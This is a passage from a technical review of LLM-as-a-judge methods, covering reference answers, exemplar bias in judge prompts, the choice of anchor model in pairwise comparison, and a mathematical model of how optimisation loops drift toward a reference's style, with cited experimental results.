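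To check a news summary for errors, a judge needs the article and is better off without a reference summary. A more powerful judge can't make up for a missing article. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 17 times as much as the cheapest, on 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Long articles are harder to use, and on one set of long documents the source improved balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Selecting the relevant passages may help. In another of their tests, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim found nearly all the errors it found with the full source, though with slightly more false alarms.

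Legal essays fall between arithmetic and summaries because the law limits which arguments are acceptable, but two good essays can still differ in wording, order and sometimes conclusion. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models write full legal opinions on 81 German exam cases. Three judges scored each essay against a reference solution, and the median was the final score. The reference solutions average 7,080 words, so a sound essay might leave out plenty of what they contain.

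As a check, Zubaer and colleagues had the judges score the reference solutions, which received 100 out of 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which received 0. This shows that the judges can recognise an identical solution and an irrelevant one, but not whether they give full credit to a good solution that argues the case differently.

Human marks are not a firm standard either. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many examiners marked the same law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for each answer were 6.47 points apart on average. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai answer that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. All three models' assessments mentioned the same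 omission but treated it as less serious.

A list of weighted criteria would settle that disagreement by specifying how many marks the missing section is worth, which a reference solution that cites the section doesn't do. Zubaer and colleagues describe DeCE, a method that extracts criteria from a reference answer and scores accuracy and coverage separately. On a set of legal questions, its scores correlated with expert judgement at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. A program can check the citations, but a lawyer still needs to check that the criteria don't turn one author's choices into requirements.

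In fiction, a judge can learn very little from one good story about what another should contain. The judge can still check limits set by the request, such as a maximum length or a particular narrator. For everything else, comparing stories in pairs is probably better than marking them one at a time, because judges' marks cluster closely near the top of the scale. None of these experiments used fiction, so this advice is inferred from results on summaries and chat answers. A team should test it on pairs of stories that readers have already compared.

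| | Arithmetic | Checking a news summary | Legal essay | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many answers are acceptable? | One value, in several forms | Many | Several lines of argument, in many wordings | No practical limit |
| Could the judge answer unaided? | Often, but it may make slips | No, it needs the article | In part, though its law may be out of date | It could write a story, but that doesn't make it a good critic |
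| Is the reference correct and complete? | Usually, after someone has checked it | It can be correct but not complete | It may be correct, but omits other sound arguments | It can't be complete |
| Is there a source or an executable check? | A program can compare the values | The article is the source | Statutes and case facts are sources, and a program can check citations | Only for limits such as length |
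| Which scoring fits best? | A program with an answer key, or a judge with a reference solution if the working matters | A judge with the article and no reference | A judge with the statutes and weighted criteria that a lawyer has checked | Reference-free comparison in pairs, tested against readers' choices |

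## Scored examples and comparison answers in the judge's prompt

When a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, developers often clarify the scale by putting a scored exemplar in the prompt, usually an answer to a different question. The exemplar should do this without changing the judge's standards. Li and colleagues began studying scoring bias because of a problem with a judge they were using to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers changed.

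Examples in the prompt can make a judge more accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the small model Qwen3 4B picked the better of two answers in four kinds of task. Its average accuracy was 79.1% with a plain prompt and 83.6% when the prompt began with seven example pairs and their correct verdicts. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions and safety questions, but the judge did slightly worse on easy chat questions. Replacing the examples with a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average to 85.3% and took about a sixth of the computation.

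In that test, an example that made the judge more generous would have done little harm, because both answers in a pair would have benefited. The risk is greater when the judge scores answers one at a time.

### A score attached to an example answer

Li and colleagues' prompt includes a reference answer to the same question, labelled "Score 5". The baseline prompt is the same without it.

Li and colleagues tested five judges on two collections of answers that people had already scored, BiGGen Bench (2,780 answers) and FLASK (2,001). Both come with reference answers for a score of 5, and the researchers added the model-written ones for scores of 1 to 4. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's scores changed when they altered its prompt.

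| Change to the prompt | Scores changed, BiGGen Bench | Scores changed, FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Score descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| Reference labelled 5 added | 45.5% | 45.6% |

Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of the other four judges' scores. GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points on BiGGen Bench and 1.6 on FLASK, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

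But many of these changes were improvements. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK without a reference, and at 0.60 and 0.63 with a reference labelled 5. The figures with a reference come from a majority vote over three runs, which may explain a little of the rise. Li and colleagues also report that, across their judges, a reference labelled 5 gave better agreement with people than no reference or one with a lower label.

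The 45% figure also can't show how much the label matters. It compares a prompt with no reference to one with both a good answer and a label, and good answers help judges even without a label.

The lower labels provide better evidence of an effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to that number, even though the answers they were grading hadn't changed. The reference text still changed along with the label, since a reference labelled 2 was written to deserve a 2. A cleaner test would label the same text 2 in one prompt and 5 in another.

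### Examples from other questions

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested exemplars that answer a different question from the one being judged. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good answer and three worse ones per question. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and its judgment counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than all the others. GPT-5.4 also scored the exemplar.

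| Example in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Good answer from the same category | 72.4% |
| Answer from a different category | 72.4% |
| Bad answer from the same category | 73.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the gains are small and uncertain. An example from another category, such as a maths answer in a prompt about safety, helped as much as a good answer from the same category. Lail and Markham infer that the example clarifies the scale in general and gives the judge no information about the subject. Averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores for each answer raised accuracy to 81.5% without any example, and adding one changed it by no more than 0.2 points.

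This test would not detect the problem with the financial assistant, because an exemplar that raises all four scores equally leaves the good answer in first place. But a team that changed its exemplar between two monthly reports might mistake the higher scores for progress.

Exemplars can also bring a judge's scores close to human ones without any sign that it has become better at telling good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, by Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave marks out of 100 to 55 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays. In one version of the test, the prompt included five other scripts, ranging from weak to strong, with their average human marks.

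| Who marked the scripts | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Judges with no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Judges with marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Judges with guidance and five marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The marked scripts raised the average mark by ten and brought every judge's marks closer to the human ones. Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 25.1 marks without guidance to 3.4 with the examples. But the judges' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. Yeadon and colleagues suspect that the judges had learned the usual range of marks and kept within it. A judge that gave every script 66 would probably have had a similarly small error.

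However, the human ranking was a poor standard because the five markers hardly agreed about which essays were better. The average correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05, so no judge could have matched them all. The essays therefore can't show whether the examples improved the judges' ability to rank, but they do show that a small average error is weak evidence of good marking when most of the marks are close together.

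### The balance of verdicts

When a prompt contains several examples, their order and mix can also affect the scores. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 72 essays by learners of English. The prompts used every possible sequence of up to three high-, medium- and low-scoring examples.

The last example had the largest effect. Yoshida's regression results imply that ending with a high-scoring essay instead of a low-scoring one, with the same overall mix of examples, raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave by about 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 5. For GPT-4 the difference was less than 0.1. The mix mattered less and its effect was inconsistent; in one version of GPT-3.5, more low-scoring examples went with slightly higher scores.

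In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found that the mix had a much larger effect on a judge that can only accept or reject. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared short answers to questions about videos with the correct answers. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people also checked 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements.

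| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When its prompt contained three accepted examples, the judge accepted more answers than people did, by 29.5 percentage points on NExT-QA and 19.5 on MSVD-QA. Three rejected examples caused no comparable drop. In this test, unbalanced examples could make the video model look much better than it was, but not worse.

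Balancing the examples hardly changed the number of wrong verdicts. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors in 200 verdicts with three accepted examples, and 82 and 69 with the two balanced sets. With three accepted examples, 66 of the 73 errors were wrong acceptances. With balanced examples, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out, so the acceptance rate stayed close to the human one even though more than a third of the verdicts were wrong.

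Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to accept answers, so examples of accepted answers strengthened this tendency while examples of rejected answers only offset it. Their results don't fit this explanation very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. They didn't record how close the judge came to the opposite verdict each time, which would have tested the explanation.

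The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one small judge and a single set of examples for each kind of imbalance. The set with three accepted answers also had a different mix of questions, with more about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this couldn't produce such a large jump, because accuracy varied by only about nine points between question types. Their argument is reasonable, but testing a second set with the usual mix would have settled the question. They didn't test prompts with four rejected examples, or judges that give scores.

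Still, this kind of imbalance is easy to create by accident. A developer who wants to show a judge what good work looks like will tend to choose good answers, perhaps from a strong model, so nearly all the examples will have an "accept" verdict.

The choice of individual examples can also matter. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets of examples at random and ran the full NExT-QA test with a single example in the prompt. The acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across the draws. If they had used only the most favourable draw, they would have reported a gain of 16 points over a prompt with no example. The average gain was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. In these runs the video model was also given the example before it answered, so some of the 18-point range may come from differences in its answers rather than in the judging.

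### The comparison answer in pairwise judging

Comparing every output with one fixed answer removes the need to define a 4, but the result then depends on that answer. Suppose four assistants each write the letter to Sam about his dog, and a perfect judge would rank the letters A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The actual judge compares each letter only with a fifth one.

| Quality of the fifth letter | A | B | C | D | Pairs told apart |
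|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than all four | Loses | Loses | Loses | Loses | 0 of 6 |
| Between A and B | Wins | Loses | Loses | Loses | 3 of 6 |
| Between B and C | Wins | Wins | Loses | Loses | 4 of 6 |
| Worse than all four | Wins | Wins | Wins | Wins | 0 of 6 |

If the fifth letter is excellent or terrible, the judge gives the same verdict all four times. Those verdicts are correct, but they don't show the team which assistant is best. A fifth letter of middling quality separates the most pairs of assistants.

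Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 difficult requests. They had judges compare the answers of 22 models in every possible pair, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. They could then calculate what ranking a team would have got by using any one model's answers as the comparison answers. They define the informativeness of a comparison model as

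$$I = \frac{1}{N \binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}\left[v_{i,a} \neq v_{i,b}\right]$$

where N is the number of requests, M is the number of models, and v is the verdict on a model's answer to request i. The formula gives the share of cases in which two models get different verdicts, like the last column of the table above. The judge could call a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss or a clear loss, so two winning models can still get different verdicts.

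These results are for four of the 22 comparison models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena.

| Comparison model | Informativeness | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (strongest) | 45.5% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
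| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | 50.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so comparing the others with it on those requests showed little about how they ranked against each other. Of the 22 models, o3 produced the least accurate ranking when its answers were used for comparison, and models in the middle generally produced the most accurate ones. The pattern held with four other judges and in a smaller test on AlpacaEval, where using Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, lowered agreement with the all-pairs ranking to 0.60.

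A team can make up for a poor comparison answer by using more requests, but it may need many more. Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the requests that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this reliably takes 617 such requests. That means about 1,010 requests in total with o3 Mini as the comparison model and 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard has 750. If the better model wins on 60% of the requests that separate them, the totals fall to about 250 with o3 Mini and 340 with o3.

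They conclude that the choice of comparison model matters about as much as the choice of judge. When all pairs were compared, agreement with the human ranking was 0.18 higher for the best judge than for the worst. Using the best comparison model instead of the worst raised agreement by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The effect of the comparison model is large enough to matter, but the two gaps aren't quite comparable, because they tested 22 comparison models and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options.

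The method assumes that if A beats the comparison answer and the comparison answer beats B, then A would beat B. Judges sometimes break this rule, and a middling comparison answer may make that more likely. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo broke it most often when the three models were similar in ability, and a middling model is similar to more of its competitors than an extreme one. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, the extra information from middling models evidently outweighed this problem, because rankings based on them still came closest to the ranking from all pairs.

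Whether a comparison answer is middling depends on the models being tested. One that worked well a year ago may now lose to every model's answer. The same can happen within an optimisation loop, where a team whose new prompt versions each win 97% of their comparisons needs stronger comparison answers to see further progress. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten requests were enough to identify the least informative comparison models, so checking takes little work.

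A team that wants to know whether a new version of an assistant is better than the current one can compare the two versions' answers directly, and doesn't need a middling answer to compare them with. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside one.

### The style of an example

If a strong model wrote the only example labelled 5 and used headings and a friendly opening, the judge might start to favour those features in answers to other questions. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Lail and Markham varied the quality and subject of their examples but not their style, and Li and colleagues used labelled answers to the same question as the answers being scored.

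There is indirect evidence that examples can pass on preferences. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected choices between pairs of chatbot answers from 32 trained annotators, then gave a judge up to eight of one annotator's past choices and asked it to predict that person's choices on new pairs. The best version was 9.9 points more accurate than a judge with no examples. The largest gains came when the examples included the annotator's own explanations, which may have stated the preferences outright. The study didn't distinguish whether those preferences concerned accuracy, tone or something else.

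Ahmad and colleagues' single-example runs also suggest that the judge's acceptance rate depends on more than the example's verdict. Two examples both carried a "reject" verdict, but the judge accepted 77.0% of the MSVD-QA answers with one and 65.0% with the other. The difference might come from the examples' wording, their subject matter or their effect on the video model.

A direct test could use pairs of answers like Soumik's, with the same content in plain prose and in markdown. The judge would score both versions of many answers, first with a prose exemplar labelled 5 in its prompt and then with the markdown version of that exemplar. If switching to the markdown exemplar raised the scores of markdown answers more than those of prose answers, the exemplar's style would have affected the scores. Repeating the test with the exemplar labelled 2 would show whether this effect depends on the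 exemplar's label or comes from exposure to the style alone.

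## How a loop pulls outputs towards a reference's style

A judge that slightly favours the style of its reference can still be accurate enough to compare two models. Suppose it compares pairs of letters to Sam that have the same content, and picks the one in the reference's style 51.2% of the time instead of 50%. A team would need more than 6,000 pairs to be reasonably sure of this preference. But an optimisation loop applies the judge's scores in every round, and each round starts from outputs that earlier rounds have already shifted towards that style.

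### One round

A round has four steps: produce, score, select and update. Suppose the model writes four drafts of the letter, and the judge gives three of them 8.0. The fourth has the same content but opens with praise for the dog, as the reference does, and gets 8.2.

In best-of-n sampling, selection means keeping the fourth draft. In reinforcement learning it is more gradual, because every draft gets a weight that determines how far the update raises or lowers its probability. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), which describes models for online shopping on WeChat, gives the formula used in a common method called GRPO:

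$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s_1, \dots, s_n) + \epsilon}$$

Here s̄ and std are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fourth draft gets a weight of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. The update therefore makes praise for the dog more likely in future letters.

If the fourth draft had scored 10 instead of 8.2, the weights would have been the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. When the drafts are otherwise tied, a tiny preference for style therefore affects the weights as much as a large one. If their scores had ranged from 4 to 9 because of differences in content, an extra 0.2 would hardly have changed the weights. Ties probably become more common as a model improves and more of its drafts get the content right.

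### How small preferences accumulate

The usual penalty for leaving the starting model is a strength b (the β of the DPO formula) multiplied by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their starting probability. The distribution that best balances score and penalty is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/b}$$

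where p₀ is the starting model and ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, include a short proof of this standard result.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the exponential can turn small score differences into large differences in how common each style is. The 51.2% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.05 under the formula that reward models use. If two styles start out equally common, the favoured one becomes 1.05 times as common as the other when b is 1, and 148 times as common when b is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues say that the best distribution has practically no variety left when b is 0.001. Real training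 usually stops well before it reaches this distribution, so these figures show the direction of the pull but overstate its size.

Repeated selection can have the same effect as a weak penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces several candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. With many candidates per pick, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^s, before rescaling. After t rounds, the result is the same as training once with the penalty set to b = 1/t. A hundred rounds would therefore turn the gap of 0.05 into the same ratio of 148 to 1. With only two candidates per pick, a small preference has about half as much effect in each round.

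### A model with one style number

A simple calculation shows where such a loop ends up. It is an illustration and not a finding about any real system. Let a single number z stand for an output's style, and let the starting model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The judge takes off points for distance from the reference's style r, so the score contains −(k/2)(z − r)², where k is the strength of the preference. Putting this into the formula above gives

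$$p^*(z) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(z-m)^2}{2v} - \frac{k\,(z-r)^2}{2b}\right)$$

The exponent is still a quadratic in z, so the result is another normal distribution. Collecting the terms in z² and z gives its precision (1 divided by the variance) and its mean:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{k}{b}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{m/v + kr/b}{1/v + k/b}$$

The mean is a weighted average of the starting style and the reference's style. For the letter to Sam, let z measure length. Suppose the starting model's letters average 130 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the reference has 180 words. Measured in standard deviations from the starting average, m = 0, v = 1 and r = 1.

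The judge from the opening example has k = 0.1, because a gap of 0.05 separates a letter of average length from one that matches the reference. The table uses Ferbach and colleagues' rule that t rounds are equivalent to b = 1/t.

| Rounds | k/b | Mean of z | Variance of z | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 130 words | 50 words |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 135 words | 48 words |
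| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 155 words | 35 words |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 175 words | 16 words |

After ten rounds, a preference that would take thousands of comparisons to detect has moved the letters halfway to the reference's length. The letters have also become more alike, because in this model the share of the variance lost always equals the share of the distance covered.

If a team trains its model directly on the references before starting the loop, as Shi and colleagues did, the outputs may already match the references' average style. The loop then reduces the variance in style without changing the average, so a team that tracks only average length will see no change.

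A starting model with less variety moves less, because the loop has fewer unusual outputs to select from. At k/b = 1, if the standard deviation were halved, the letters would cover a fifth of the distance instead of half.

A stronger penalty also slows the movement, but it limits improvements in content as well as changes in style. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared such penalties with a method that retrains a model on its own earlier solutions. On the PantryPlan task, a penalty of 0.3 kept far more variety, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% vs. 79.7%). On MathIR, the same penalty kept more variety, but the model solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the other method.

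### Drift without a reference

Now suppose the judge has no reference and its score rises with the letter's length, as kz. The same calculation gives a mean of m + kv/b and leaves the variance at v.

| k/b | Judge with a 180-word reference | Judge that likes length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 words, standard deviation 35 | 180 words, standard deviation 50 |
| 9 | 175 words, standard deviation 16 | 580 words, standard deviation 50 |

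The reference-based loop slows down as it approaches its target, while the reference-free loop has no target. At k/b = 1, the reference-free loop's letters happen to average 180 words, so someone who checked only the average might conclude that the letters were imitating the reference. Checking the spread of lengths, which has not changed, or running a few more rounds would show that they were not.

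In practice, the drift has limits. A judge's scale stops at 10, most judges would presumably mark down a 580-word note about a dog, and the starting model may never write one.

A judge with a reference can also have other preferences. If its score is −(k/2)(z − r)² + gz, where k is the weight on matching the reference and g is the strength of the other preference, the loop's target moves from r to r + g/k. The letters then move towards 190 words instead of 180 if g is a fifth of k, and towards 230 if g equals k. So a reference can restrain a judge's other preferences, but only in proportion to the weight the judge gives to matching it.

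### When quality has its own best style

So far the score has ignored whether the letters are any good. Suppose quality also depends on length and is highest at some value c, which adds −(q/2)(z − c)² to the score. The two terms combine into one with its peak at

$$\frac{kr + qc}{k + q}$$

This is a compromise between the reference's style and the best style. Weakening the penalty or running more rounds brings the letters closer to the compromise, but only changing the balance between k and q can move them past it to the best style.

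In this example, the starting model's outputs already have the right average length, 130 words, but the reference is 230 words long. If both terms have equal weight, the loop moves outputs towards 180 words. The last column shows the average squared distance from the best length, so lower is better.

| (k + q)/b | Average length | Standard deviation | Squared distance from 130 words |
|---|---|---|---|
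| 0 | 130 words | 50 words | 2,500 |
| 1 | 155 words | 35 words | 1,875 |
| 9 | 175 words | 16 words | 2,275 |
| No penalty | 180 words | 0 | 2,500 |

The letters first get better, because the loop removes those that are much too short or much too long. Then they get worse as their average length keeps moving away from 130 words. By the end they are no better than at the start, although the judge's average score has risen throughout. A team that stopped early would see a real improvement and might reasonably expect more.

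### Theory of imperfect scores

Researchers have found a similar rise and fall in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. As training against a less accurate reward model continued, true quality first grew with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or declined.

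Aouad and colleagues ask how much quality a loop can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons. They treat the quality of each possible output as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model and p is the share of all outputs that are possible answers to a given request. The drift calculation above contains the same square root, since moving the mean by d standard deviations takes a divergence of d²/2. The other term limits what the data can support. It rises slowly. If a tenth of all outputs are possible answers (p = 0.1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about half. Tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large reward model, fitted the predicted growth closely.

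However, in this theory, the errors come from having too little data. A judge whose prompt rewards resemblance would keep rewarding it no matter how many comparisons the team collected, so the limit has little direct bearing on style convergence.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are very rare and the errors are unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. If extreme errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can reach enormous scores without its outputs improving. This worst case can't happen if the score has an upper limit. Judges' marks have one, and so does the resemblance term above, which can't exceed the value for a perfect match.

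The condition that errors are unrelated to quality is harder to meet, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In one of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the score looks unbiased. But as selection gets stricter, more of the top scores come from middling outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores, and average quality falls back to its starting level. The error also depends on quality in the letter example, because length determines both how good a letter is and how closely it resembles the reference.

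### Several references

Whether using more references preserves variety depends on how the scorer combines them. Suppose one reference for the letter has 80 words and another has 180, and the starting model's letters again average 130.

If the scorer averages the two resemblance scores, the sum of squares simplifies to

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k}{2}(z-r_i)^2 = -\frac{k}{2}(z-\bar{r})^2 + \text{constant}$$

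The loop behaves exactly as if it had a single reference at the average, r̄. At k/b = 9, nearly all the letters are about 130 words long, although neither reference is that length. The standard deviation of their lengths is 16 words, the same as with one reference. The difference between the references changes only the constant, which doesn't affect training.

If the scorer uses only the closest reference, there are two targets. At k/b = 9, half the letters cluster around 85 words and half around 175. Both groups remain common only if their scores are almost equal. If b were 0.1 and the judge gave the shorter letters an extra 0.5 for some other reason, they would become 148 times as common as the longer ones. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, two outputs with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, so equal scores don't make a rare style as common as the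 others.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the best match among three references for the content half of its reward. A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and extracts keywords for each one from the references. For every key point, the output gets the score of whichever reference it matches best, so it can follow one reference on the first point and another on the second. The other half of the reward deliberately pulls the output towards a reference's style, using small programs that check whether the output has properties of the reference, such as its length and markdown formatting.

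A third option is to pick one standard at random for each selection. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that a loop with two randomly alternating reward functions can settle on a stable mixture of outputs. The shares depend on how often the loop uses each function. The mixture corrects itself because each function boosts the outputs it scores highly relative to the current average score. When the outputs that score highly under one function become rare, the average under that function falls, so the next selection with it boosts them more.

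The proof requires each function to score the other's top-rated outputs much lower than its own. This condition is hard to meet in the letter example. When the two references are used equally often and each selection is made from many candidates, both lengths survive only if a judge with the 180-word reference would choose a 180-word letter over an 80-word one more than 88% of the time, and a judge with the 80-word reference would choose the 80-word letter equally reliably. If the preference is weaker, picking a reference at random has much the same effect as averaging, and all the letters still end up at about 130 words.

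Training can also target resemblance without a judge. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a method in which a copy of the model reads a correct example answer, and training pulls the original model's word probabilities towards the copy's. They prove that the best distribution under this objective favours outputs that the example makes more likely, even among equally correct ones. When there are several examples, their formula averages over them. In their experiments, neither using three examples nor drawing examples from a more varied collection restored the lost variety.

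### What the model omits

The calculation changes style while keeping content fixed, which is rarely possible in real text. A longer letter has room for another reason or a suggested solution, and a loop that favours length may add them. Some of the movement towards a reference could therefore be an improvement in content. The quality term accounts for part of this, but only on the assumption that somebody knows the best style.

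Judges' scores are also noisy. If the noise is unrelated to style, it doesn't change where the loop ends up for a given b, but it slows down a method like GRPO, because noisy scores have a larger spread and the formula divides by that spread. The 0.2 points for praising the dog would count for much less if the other drafts' scores varied by a point or two at random.

The formula also allows training to find any output that has some probability in the starting model, however small. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified setting, that wrong scores for very improbable outputs have almost no effect on reinforcement learning. If the model almost never opens with praise for the dog, the judge's preference for such openings will barely affect training. The paper also proves that some errors help, because an undeserved low score for a common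 but mediocre output can stop training from getting stuck on it. A judge that marks down mediocre letters for not resembling an excellent reference might therefore speed up improvement.

Variety could also fall further than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model often can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. If the penalty is weak, the best distribution the model can represent may concentrate on a few acceptable outputs.

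Finally, the reference's style may be better. In Shi and colleagues' tests, judges agreed with people more often when their prompts rewarded closeness to GPT-4o's answers, which suggests that those answers were worth resembling in at least some respects. If the reference has the best style, r equals c, and every step towards the reference is an improvement.

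## Training experiments with model-written references

The calculation in the previous section predicts that a loop will pull outputs towards a reference's style, but not how large the effect will be in real training. Several teams have trained models on model-written references. Most reported benchmark scores, but few measured whether the outputs had moved closer to the references' style.

### Copying the references

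The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, needs no score. It raises the probability of each word of the reference, given the words before it, so the model learns the reference's phrasing along with its facts.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is an early study of open models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the models had trouble detecting these weaknesses.

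Later experiments show a milder version of the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini. The model's average on five instruction-following benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 26.7, and its average on four tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding rose from 65.7 to 68.8. With 100,000 answers, the instruction-following average reached 30.5, but the average on the other four tests fell to 66.6. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 60.4, down from 66.8 before fine-tuning.

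Training on a stronger model's answers can also hurt a model when the style is unfamiliar. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Qwen3-8B lost the most performance when trained on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, one of three stronger models. The paper links this to differences in wording between the two models. But by its own measure, DeepSeek-R1's answers were originally just as different from Qwen3-8B's (a similarity of 0.846, compared with 0.849 for GPT-OSS-120B), so wording can't be the whole explanation.

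### A judge that sees the reference

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction and judged its own answers in pairs, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The judging prompt, RefEval, includes an instruction to consider how closely each output matches the reference. The best and worst answers to each instruction became a training pair for DPO.

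For comparison, they also picked the training pairs in four other ways, including with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
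| Fine-tuning, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with self-judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
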